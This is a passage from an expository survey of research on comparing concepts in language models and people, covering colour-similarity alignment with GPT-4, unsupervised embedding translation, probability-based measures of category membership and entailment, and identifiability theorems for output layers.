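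### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used this method to compare people's colour judgements with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The human data came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who rated the similarity of pairs of 93 colours. The researchers averaged the ratings within each group. The models rated the same pairs from hex codes, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. For comparison, the researchers also computed distances between the colours in two standard colour spaces: RGB, which uses those three amounts directly, and LAB, which is designed to approximate the differences people see. They ran the algorithm from 500 starting points for each comparison.

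| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation, using names | Correct pairs, without names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random pairing would match about one colour in 93, or 1.1%. GPT-4 matched 85, and the low score for RGB suggests that GPT-4 did more than compare the numbers in the colour codes. These differences were hard to predict from the correlations. LAB's correlation was just below GPT-4's and above GPT-3.5's, yet its best pairing mismatched most of the colours. GPT-3.5's errors were smaller, since it tended to pair a colour with a similar one.

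A low matching rate is not good evidence that two systems have different concepts. People with red-green colour blindness matched the other group on only 7 of the 93 colours, but many of them know that blood is red, can discuss red wine and defer to others about which paint is red. On an externalist view, they have the ordinary concept of red. But their ratings show that red has different neighbours for them, which matters more to someone who individuates concepts by conceptual role.

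The 91.4% figure also comes from comparing GPT-4 with an average over hundreds of people, not with any individual. It does not show that GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do, a question Kawakita and colleagues left open because they had no access to the model's vectors.

### Translating between text models

A *text embedding model* turns a whole passage into one vector, and search engines use these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. When two models embed the same sentence, the individual numbers in their vectors normally don't correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a system could learn to translate one model's vectors into another's without seeing any sentence embedded by both models.

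Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network misclassifies as real. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back must also give roughly the original vector, and translation must preserve the similarities between passages. The researchers then translated the vectors of 8,192 new passages and checked whether each was closest to the target model's own vector for that passage.

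It did so for 82% to 100% of passages when the two models came from different underlying networks. Pairs built on the same network, BERT, are weaker evidence, because their vectors nearly always matched without translation. The method worked less well on kinds of text the translator had not trained on. On medical records, accuracy for models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several random starts and kept the best result.

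In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) repeated the main experiment with a much simpler method. It sorts each model's vectors into about 20 clusters, which roughly correspond to topics, and matches one model's clusters to the other's using only the similarities between clusters within each model. It repeats this 30 times, combines the results, and looks for a single rotation that turns one model's space into the other's. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the method can work only if the similarities between vectors are already nearly the same in both models. With 60,000 sentences in all, the method found the right match for 96% to 100% of test sentences for every pair of models, though for one pair it sometimes found a poorer solution, with about 90% correct.

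This replication is stronger evidence for shared relations than the original, because a rotation, unlike a flexible translator, cannot distort a space to make it fit. But the test matches passages, and a passage about penguins in a zoo involves many concepts at once. The test could match nearly every passage correctly between two models even if only one of them classified bats as birds.

In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) joined the first part of one image classifier to the last part of another, using a rotation found without paired examples. On handwritten digits, the joined network was 96.6% accurate, compared with 96.8% when they used known pairs to find the rotation. But for English and French word vectors, and for CLIP, their method often needed some known pairs.

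Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, tried to match photographs with captions using separate image and language models. The original vec2vec did little better than chance. Their own method did better, but on average about 15% of the captions were still closer to a photograph than its own caption was. The figure for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images was 0.06%. Even without matched pairs to learn from, their method sorted small pictures into ten categories, such as ships and horses, with 47% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. So the relations between broad kinds of thing carry over from text to images, but most of the finer ones do not.

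### Symmetry, missing concepts and failed searches

An algorithm can fail to match two systems even when they have the same structure. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, Gromov-Wasserstein matching was the best of several standard methods for models with different underlying networks, but it got almost no pairs right. Dar's method later matched the same models almost perfectly, so the earlier search had missed structure that the models shared. Researchers who know the true pairing can check for this by comparing its mismatch with that of the pairing the algorithm found. If the true pairing has the lower mismatch, the search failed. If it has the higher mismatch, the systems differ in a way that favours the wrong pairing.

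Symmetry causes a different problem, which a better search cannot solve. If a system had only twelve hues, evenly spaced around a circle, rotating or reflecting the circle would leave every distance the same, so 24 pairings would fit equally well. GPT-4's high matching rate was possible only because the 93 colours are not arranged so evenly. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that a lack of symmetry also explains why some spaces are easier to align than others. Two concepts that differ in only a few respects, such as two species of finch, are nearly interchangeable, so a little noise can cause each to be matched to the other's counterpart.

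Most of these tests also give both systems the same concepts. Kawakita and colleagues used the same 93 colours throughout, and Roads and Love kept only the concepts that their systems had in common. In its standard form, Gromov-Wasserstein matching must assign all of each concept's weight, so even a concept with no counterpart gets a partner. ABSURDIST can leave concepts unpaired. In one demonstration, each system had three concepts that matched and one that did not, and the algorithm paired only the matching ones. But if a model has two overlapping concepts of rhyme and a person has one, no one-to-one pairing is correct.

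### Human text as a common source

Two language models may have similar structures because both learned from what people write. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that models organise concepts in much the same way as WikiData, a database of facts that people compiled, and that the similarity is greater for larger and better models. Kawakita and colleagues note that their participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT-4 probably learned mainly from English. GPT-4 might therefore reproduce how English speakers describe colours.

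The resemblance does not depend on sharing the same documents. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied models that each learned a single language, from texts that were not translations of one another. A rotation could still map one model's vectors to another's, and the models were more alike when their languages were closely related. However, the researchers fitted the rotation using translated sentences, so they did not test matching without labels. Some evidence also comes from data other than text. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) aligned, without paired samples, vectors derived from different people's brain scans, taken while they looked at photographs.

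If concepts are individuated by their roles, two models that learned the same roles from the same books share those concepts, just as two pupils of one teacher can. But because the models may have copied the structure from human writing, their agreement is poor evidence that the world forces any capable learner to form these concepts.

### Newman's objection

Max Newman objected that structure alone is too easy to match, and Søgaard had to answer this objection. Newman was responding to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. If Newman is right, saying that some things have a certain structure, without saying which relations are involved, tells us only how many things there are.

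The distances of 1, 2 and 2.5 between the concepts of a robin, a penguin and a bat could also be the distances in kilometres between three villages. An algorithm that compares only distances would match the three concepts to the villages perfectly, although the concept of a robin is not the concept of a village. Goldstone and Rogosky accept this limit, and say that finding corresponding concepts does not tell us what they mean.

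The objection doesn't make the matching results trivial, because the researchers fixed the relations before they looked for a match. Kawakita and colleagues used rated similarity for both people and GPT-4, so they could not invent a relation for GPT-4 that would copy the human table. LAB and RGB each had the right number of colours and still failed to match. Large structures are also much less likely than three distances to match by accident.

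However, fixing the relation brings back part of Fodor and Lepore's worry. The test removes the names of the colours but keeps the name of the relation, since it assumes that GPT-4's ratings of "similar" express similarity. The high matching rate supports that assumption, because ratings of something unrelated would be unlikely to fit the human table so well. But the matching rate would not distinguish GPT-4 from a system with the same pattern of ratings whose "colours" were something else.

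Some information from outside the structure therefore has to connect it to the world, but a little may be enough. In one of Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations, with fifteen concepts and 0.6% noise, the algorithm got 31% of the pairs right from the relations alone. When they gave it one correct pair at the start, accuracy rose well above 35.6%, the most it could have reached by fixing only that pair, because each correct pair helps to identify the others.

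## Measuring concepts with probabilities

GPT-4 wrote its colour ratings as numbers in its answers. A researcher who can directly measure the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no" gets finer evidence, but these probabilities depend on more than the concept. A model may favour "yes" whatever the question, or respond differently to two wordings of the same question.

### From "yes" and "no" to a graded score

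Suppose that after the question "Is a bat a bird?" model B assigns "yes" a probability of 0.36 and "no" a probability of 0.54, with the other 0.10 spread over tokens such as "well". The ratio of "yes" to "no" is 0.36 / 0.54, or 0.67. The natural logarithm of this ratio, the *log-odds*, is −0.41. Log-odds of 0 mean that the two answers are equally probable, and positive values mean that "yes" is more probable. Log-odds spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the log-odds by 0.70, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises them by only 0.04.

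Part of the −0.41 may come from a general preference for "yes". To remove it, the researcher can also ask the reverse question, "Is a bat something other than a bird?" If the log-odds are the sum of a membership score m and a preference b for "yes", the two questions give

m + b and −m + b.

The value m is half the difference between the two log-odds, and b is half their sum. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.80 on the reverse question, which gives log-odds of 1.39. Then m is (−0.41 − 1.39) / 2 = −0.90, and b is 0.49. The researcher repeats this with other wordings and averages the results.

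| Wording | "Yes", original | "Yes", reversed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a bat a bird? | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.90 |
| Would you call a bat a bird? | 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.97 |
| Does a bat belong to the category of birds? | 0.15 | 0.90 | −1.97 |
| Average | | | −1.28 |

An average of −1.28 corresponds to a probability of 0.22, about half the original 0.40 but still far above the person's 0.03. The spread between wordings should also be reported, because scores that range from −0.90 to −1.97 can't support fine comparisons. The correction also assumes that the preference for "yes" is the same in both questions and that the model responds to the words "other than". If those words had no effect, the model would answer both questions alike, and every item would score close to 0.

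Researchers can also estimate typicality without asking the model a question. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is for a model, and texts about typical members of a category should be less improbable. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used this to test whether models could pick the more typical of two members of Italian categories. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was almost 20% more accurate when the two items differed a lot in typicality for people than when they differed little.

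### What a low probability can mean

A sentence can be improbable because it is false, because it describes something odd, or because it contains rare words. *Shades of Zero* (2025) measured *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a probability, for sentences about events of different kinds. Average surprisal rose from probable events to improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones, and was highest for sentences with faulty syntax. A baseline that used only counts of word sequences did not separate the four kinds of event, so the neural models must have learned more than which words often occur together.

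Individual comparisons are less dependable than the averages. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that whether a model rated a possible sentence as more probable than an impossible one depended on how typical the critical word was and how closely it related to the context. An impossible sentence with a fitting word can get a higher probability than a possible one with an odd word. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) raises a similar doubt about grammar. It used eight models to compare 50 grammatical sentences with versions that were rarer, ungrammatical or odd in meaning.

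A sentence's probability also can't capture all the structure in people's judgements. People often disagree when they sort events into probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable, so each event gets four proportions, one for each category. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) points out that adding up a sentence's log probabilities gives only a single number. Two events could get the same number even if people agreed about one and were split between "improbable" and "impossible" about the other.

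When we ask a model a yes-or-no question, we always compare the probabilities of the same two answers. The rarity of "penguin" therefore affects the result less than when we compare "A penguin is a bird" with "A bat is a bird". This is a reason to prefer the question for measuring concepts, although its wording can still affect the result.

### Measured and stated probabilities

Asking a question raises a different problem, because the model has to understand the question as well as have the concept. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing six models. In the direct method, they gave a model the words "The archer released the" and compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview". In the other, they asked the model which of the two words was more likely to come next and compared their probabilities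 after the question. Other tasks tested grammar by comparing the probabilities of two sentences, or by asking whether each was a good sentence of English.

The direct method nearly always chose the sensible or grammatical option at least as often as questioning the model did. The two methods agreed less as the question became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to correctly answer a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge. They suggest treating its probabilities for sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance.

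This result shows that a measured probability depends on how the researcher obtains it. It does not strictly compare measured probabilities with stated ones, because both methods read probabilities from the distribution. The researcher could give model B the words "A penguin is a kind of" instead of asking a question, but then "bird" would share the probability with "seabird" and "flightless", which are also correct continuations. Hu and Levy did not test chat models, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them. Without access to probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question 100 times and count the answers. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.94, her estimate will typically be off by about 0.02.

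Stated probabilities add another step, since the model has to express its uncertainty as a number or a word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that models' stated confidence is less reliable than the confidence implicit in their token probabilities, and more often too high. The paper also cites a study in which stated confidence was close to the maximum whether or not the answer was correct.

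More recent results are mixed. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models include words such as "probably" in their answers and converted the words to numbers using people's ratings. They then checked how well these numbers separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With GPT-4o on science questions, the words scored 0.047 higher than a standard measure based on token probabilities. On school mathematics problems the words scored 0.41, worse than guessing, and token probabilities did better in many of the other tests.

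So neither kind of probability is always the better guide. These studies also tested confidence that an answer is correct, which differs from graded membership. Someone can be 99% sure that a penguin is a bird and still think it's a poor example of a bird. A model that states 99% for both the robin and the penguin may be reporting its confidence accurately, even if it treats the robin as far more typical.

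### How chat training changes the distribution

Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs in text. If 60% of similar passages continue with "yes", the ideal probability of "yes" is 0.60. Training on people's preferences instead aims to make highly rated answers more probable. If raters always prefer the correct answer, this training makes it more probable even where ordinary text is divided.

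One common method maximises a reward for good answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible result under this objective shifts the log-odds of "yes" by

(reward for "yes" − reward for "no") / β,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that model B's probabilities come from its base version, and that training moves the log-odds by 2 towards the correct answer on every item.

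| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| Penguin | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Bat | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Toy duck | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The robin and the penguin are now only 0.08 apart in probability, down from 0.38. Their log-odds are still 3.49 apart, so the graded structure remains visible on that scale. The log-odds gap between the penguin and the bat has grown from 0.81 to 4.81. Someone who tested only the trained version might conclude that model B had always distinguished bats from birds well. Real training is unlikely to shift every item equally, so it could also change their order.

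Today's models concentrate heavily on a few answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. For example, "Sahara" made up 99% of the answers in one category, and "oak" made up 95% in another. By contrast, the most common answer for reptiles made up only 27%. When asked for any English word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

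It is unclear how much of this comes from chat training, because the models also differed in size and developer. The most common answer took an average share of 64% among models from major laboratories, and 56% among smaller open models, search models and models trained to play a persona. We also can't infer how a model would classify a birch from the fact that it names an oak when asked for a tree, so the models' agreement is more about the examples they usually name than about the extensions of their concepts.

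### Tests of coherence

If probabilities describe a consistent opinion, the probability that a bat is a bird and the probability that it is not should sum to 1. Model B's answers to the first wording were 0.40 and 0.80, which sum to 1.20. But in the account above, the two values sum to 1 only if the model has no preference for "yes", so a different sum may reflect only that preference. The correction does not solve this problem, because it uses the same two answers and always produces scores that sum to 1. The researcher would have to estimate the preference from other items, such as robins and hammers, and then check whether it explains the result for the bat.

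Another test uses conditional probabilities. Any coherent set of probabilities satisfies

P(bird) × P(flies, if bird) = P(flies) × P(bird, if flies).

For model B, the probability that Tib flies if it is a bird is 0.97, and the probability that it is a bird if it flies is 0.90. So if the researcher asks about Tib without giving any information, model B should give "bird" 0.93 (0.90 / 0.97) times the probability it gives "flies". For the person, the ratio is 0.59. If model B gave "bird" 0.30 and "flies" 0.60, its probabilities would be incoherent. Researchers can use the same kind of rule to guide a search for an internal state that carries a model's verdicts. But coherent probabilities would not show that model B has the ordinary concept of a bird, because a system that used "bird" to mean "flying animal" could also have them.

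Petridis and colleagues ran two similar tests on stated probabilities. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for words such as "likely". They compared the answers with human averages pooled from 20 earlier studies, then added up the numbers for each pair of opposite words.

| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 |
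| Very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 |

The models' sums were closer to 100 than people's, which makes the models less like people in this respect but not necessarily better at reasoning. A sum below 100 can be coherent, because an event with a 50% chance is neither likely nor unlikely, and nothing requires people to use the two words for ranges that mirror each other exactly.

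In the second test, a model had to describe a number with a word or short phrase and later turn that phrase back into a number. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four smaller models were off by more than 25. A model that uses few phrases will make some errors because each phrase has to cover many numbers. GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers in the second step, which makes the smallest possible average error about 1.7. The low errors show that the best models use these phrases consistently, but a model with an unusual scale could also convert its own phrases back accurately, so the test doesn't show that the phrases mean the same thing to people.

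### Markov chain elicitation

Yes-or-no questions work well for a short list of items, but not for a category with millions of possible members, such as all the colours a strawberry might have. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* is a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too large to tabulate. Psychologists adapted it so that a person's choices determine each next sample, and the same procedure works with a language model.

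The procedure starts from any item x and proposes another item, x′. The model chooses which of the two fits the category better. The winner becomes the current item, and a new proposal challenges it. The method assumes that the model chooses the challenger with probability

A = p(x′) / (p(x′) + p(x)),

where p is the distribution of examples that the model associates with the category. This is the *Barker acceptance rule*. The proposals must also be symmetric, so that x is as likely to lead to a proposal of x′ as x′ is to a proposal of x.

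Suppose that for "bird" the values of p are 0.6 for the robin, 0.3 for the penguin and 0.1 for the bat, and that the challenger is equally likely to be either of the two items that are not current. If the robin is current, the penguin challenges it half of the time and wins with probability 0.3 / 0.9, so the chain moves from robin to penguin with probability 0.17. The chain moves from penguin to robin with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.33. The table gives the probabilities of all the moves.

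| Current item | To robin | To penguin | To bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Penguin | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Bat | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

If the chain starts at the bat, after one step it is at the robin, the penguin or the bat with probabilities 0.43, 0.38 and 0.20. After three steps the probabilities are 0.57, 0.32 and 0.10, already close to p. They settle at p because, once there, the chain moves between any two items equally often in each direction. The robin is current 60% of the time and loses to the penguin in 1/6 of those steps, or 10% of all steps. The penguin is current 30% of the time and loses to the robin in 1/3 of those steps, which is also 10% of all steps. The winners over a long run are therefore samples from p.

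All this depends on the acceptance rule. If the model always chose the better example, the chain would reach the robin and stay there, and the researcher would conclude that nothing else is a bird. Even a less extreme preference for the better example would distort the result. If the model chose in proportion to the cubes of the values, the chain would spend 89% of its time at the robin instead of 60%. Chat training may sharpen choices in this way, so the values implied by a model's choices may differ from how strongly it associates each item with the category.

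*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) tested the method on GPT-4 with six objects, specifying colours by hue, saturation and lightness. It compared the method with three alternatives: asking GPT-4 directly for an object's colour, asking whether random colours matched the object, and *Gibbs sampling*, in which GPT-4 repeatedly filled in one missing number of a colour code. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people adjusted colours with a slider. The table gives the distance between GPT-4's distribution and people's, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

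| Object | Asked outright | Random colours | Chain of choices | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The chain of choices came closest to people for four of the six objects, but even its best distance was 0.81. Part of this distance may come from the measurement. Zhu and colleagues divided the colours into 1,800 cells but had only 500 samples in each chain, so two sets of samples from the same distribution would also have differed. The distance between two groups of people would help show how large this effect is, but the comparison did not include that distance.

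Judging the methods by how closely they match people also partly assumes that GPT-4's colour concepts are like ours. If its concept of a lemon's colour differs from ours, the method that reveals it best could score worse. The experiment does show that different methods give different pictures of GPT-4's colour concepts, as Suresh and colleagues found with GPT-3's similarity structures.

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) describes a later, related method that uses language models to sample from a joint distribution over meaningful variables instead of token sequences. For Tib, the variables could be whether it is a bird and whether it can fly, and the model would repeatedly update each one given the other. If the model's conditional probabilities were not consistent with a single joint distribution, the chain of updates could still converge, but the result might depend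 on their order.

### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

"Tib is a penguin" entails "Tib is a bird", which means that the second sentence is true whenever the first is. Such entailments are part of a concept's role, and in theory a researcher could find them without asking the model anything. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves this for a model that has learned the probabilities of texts perfectly, provided that the texts' writers follow certain rules.

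Their simplest writers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. For these writers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Suppose that Tib is equally likely to be a penguin, a robin or a bat, and that the only sentences are "Tib is a penguin", "Tib is a bird" and "Tib is an animal". All three are true of the penguin, two of the robin and one of the bat. A text can say "penguin" and then "bird" only if Tib is a penguin, which gives a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. Saying "penguin" twice has the same probability, so "penguin" entails "bird". In the other direction, saying "bird" and then "penguin" has a probability of 1/27, or 0.04, but saying "bird" twice has a probability of 0.12, because it can also happen when Tib is a robin. "Bird" therefore doesn't entail "penguin".

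People don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also considered writers who try to be informative and brief. These *Gricean* speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, say y after x with a probability proportional to

e^(α × information that y adds to x − cost of y),

where α sets how much they care about information. If x entails y, then y adds nothing. How probable y is, compared with ending the text, then depends only on its cost, exactly as it does when the writer has just said y itself. This gives the test

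p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of a text. "I have two cats. I have a cat." is as pointless as "I have a cat. I have a cat."

In practice, we can't estimate these probabilities by counting sentences in a corpus. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting would require about 10^10 sentences of text for four-word sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on, and about ten million times as much for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence absent from its training data, but its estimates for such rare texts may be poor.

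Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and the Llama 2 family. Their score was the logarithm of the left side of the equation minus the logarithm of the right side. In theory, it is about 0 when x entails y and higher otherwise. On four general datasets, the score separated entailed sentences from the rest better than chance, and better language models tended to do better. But the entailed sentences had the higher scores, contrary to the theory. Only some constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or", followed the prediction.

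The problem is probably the assumption about speakers. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that the five preceding sentences already entailed. After checking by hand, they found that these made up 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in news articles. On a cautious estimate, they would make up at most about 0.005% of sentences, or one in 22,000, if writers avoided redundancy. Real writers repeat themselves, often to explain something.

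The reversed test still shows that the models' probabilities carry information about entailment, but it no longer follows from the theorem, because the researchers needed labelled examples to find out whether a high score indicated entailment or its absence. An entailed sentence also often shares words or a topic with the one before it, which could raise its probability whatever the logical relation. A high score for "penguin" and "bird" therefore suggests that a model links the two concepts by entailment, but it is weaker evidence than a correct answer about Tib.

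### What "likely" means to people and to models

People and models can both put a number on the word "likely", so their concepts of it can be compared more directly than most. The 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested in 2026 ranked eleven probability words in the same order as people do, and gave almost the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models' numbers were mostly higher than people's. There was some evidence that this gap was larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but only by about two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

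The largest difference between models and people was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. Some people in the earlier studies put "possible" close to zero and others close to fifty, so the human average may describe hardly anyone, while the models' average resembles the second group's answer. When also asked for an explanation, several of the strongest models gave more varied numbers for "possible" than before. They may have switched between the two readings of the word, but ten answers per model are too few to tell.

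Asking about the word alone also doesn't test how a model interprets it in a sentence. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models interpreted an expression as a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they judged true. People do this too, but much less. A model could therefore match people on "likely" in isolation but interpret "It is likely that penguins can fly" quite differently from them.

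Duan and colleagues report fitted values for GPT-4o that look much less like human values. They took GPT-4o's answers to science questions and found, for each phrase, the number that best predicted whether an answer containing it was correct. The human values come from a separate table of ratings.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
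| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

Duan and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental misalignment between GPT-4o and people. But GPT-4o was among the models that ranked "likely" above "even chance" when Petridis and colleagues asked. The human figures and those of Petridis and colleagues measure what number a person or model assigns to a word, while the fitted values measure how often GPT-4o was right when it used the word. A weather forecaster who says "likely" and is usually wrong has the ordinary concept but poor judgement. The fitted values may also be unreliable, since "confident", "positive" and "sure" all got exactly 0.839, which suggests that there was too little data to separate them.

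### Models that predict people's words equally well

The best-established human data for next-word probabilities come from the *cloze* task, in which people fill in the end of a sentence. The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who give it. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee". At least 100 people completed each sentence in a dataset of 3,085 such sentences.

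*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared these answers with the predictions of Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text. Larger models fitted the answers better, and the best, with 2.8 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.49. Even that model spread its probability too widely, assigning only about 0.25 to words that three-quarters of people gave. Rescaling the probabilities so that those of the human answers summed to 1 did not remove the problem. Smaller models usually predict people's reading times better, so which model seems most human depends on the measure.

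Two models that fit human data well may still work differently. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on the same sentences. GPT-2 and a small version of Pythia correlated with the human data to similar degrees, at most 0.45, and their probabilities correlated with each other at 0.92. RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in gaps anywhere in a text, fitted the human data somewhat less well.

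The researchers then converted the internal state at each layer into a next-token distribution, as if that layer were the last. The words that people had given became more probable gradually in Pythia, whereas in GPT-2 their probabilities changed sharply just before the output. The most probable tokens in Pythia's early layers were mostly brackets and punctuation, with words taking over later. In GPT-2, they were common words such as "the" almost from the start. In RoBERTa, they were words at first, fragments in the middle layers and then words again.

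Some of this contrast may come from the conversion. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them, but Pythia uses separate ones, so its early states may carry information about words that the conversion can't show. Even if the contrast is real, it would not be a reason for Davidson and Dennett to attribute different concepts to GPT-2 and Pythia. It could matter to Piantadosi and Hill, but a difference in when "hive" becomes probable isn't in itself a difference in how the models relate hives to bees.

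## What output distributions prove about internal representations

GPT-2 and Pythia gave similar probabilities but may have reached them differently. Researchers have also asked what would follow if two models gave exactly the same next-token probabilities in every context. *Identifiability* is the extent to which a model's output distribution determines its internal representations, and researchers have proved theorems about it for the last step of a language model's computation.

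### From a vector to a probability

Whatever its earlier layers do, a language model finishes by computing a vector f(x) for the context x, called the *embedding*. It also stores a vector g(y), the *unembedding*, for every token y in its vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products, written f(x)·g(y). This score is the token's *logit*. The model then turns the logits into probabilities:

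P(y | x) = e^(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ e^(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

The bottom of the fraction is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The log-odds of y against another token y₀ are

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose model C has only three tokens and uses vectors of two numbers. It stores (1, 0) for "nested", (0, 1) for "flew" and (0, 0) for "slept". Model D stores (2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0) for the same tokens. The two models also have different embeddings for three contexts, but their probabilities are the same.

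| Context | Embedding in C | Embedding in D | "nested" | "flew" | "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robin | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The penguin | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| The bat | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 2) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

After "The robin", for example, the logit of "nested" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 in model C and 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2 in model D. The first number in each of D's embeddings is half of C's and the second is double, but D's stored vectors cancel both changes.

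### The linear identifiability theorem

Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that a simple relation of this kind must hold whenever two such models have identical outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate the result. It applies to two models with the same vocabulary, the same number of dimensions and the same probabilities in every context. One of them must also satisfy the *diversity condition*, which means that its embeddings span all the dimensions and so do the differences g(y) − g(y₀). There is then a matrix M, which has an inverse, such that

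f(x) = M f′(x)

for every context x, where f and f′ are the two models' embeddings. Between C and D, M doubles the first number and halves the second.

The proof uses a matrix L whose columns are differences g(y) − g(y₀), as many as there are dimensions. L′ is the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. The log-odds of these tokens relative to y₀ are Lᵀf(x) in the first model and L′ᵀf′(x) in the second, and they are equal because the models' outputs are the same. Under the diversity condition, we can choose tokens for which Lᵀ has an inverse, so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x).

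The diversity condition is easy to meet for language models. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so the differences between its stored vectors very probably span the whole space.

A linear map keeps straight lines straight, so if a flat boundary separates contexts about birds from other contexts in one model, a corresponding flat boundary separates them in the other. A linear probe looks for such a boundary, so it can do equally well on both models.

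Distances between embeddings, however, can differ between models with the same next-token probabilities. In model C, the embedding for the robin is 2 from the penguin's and 3 from the bat's. In model D, it is 4 from the penguin's and 1.5 from the bat's. A researcher who measured similarity by distance would conclude that C groups the robin with the penguin and D groups it with the bat. The theorem also doesn't show that the first number in an embedding, or any other single direction, has a special meaning, because a map that mixed the two numbers could also leave the outputs unchanged.

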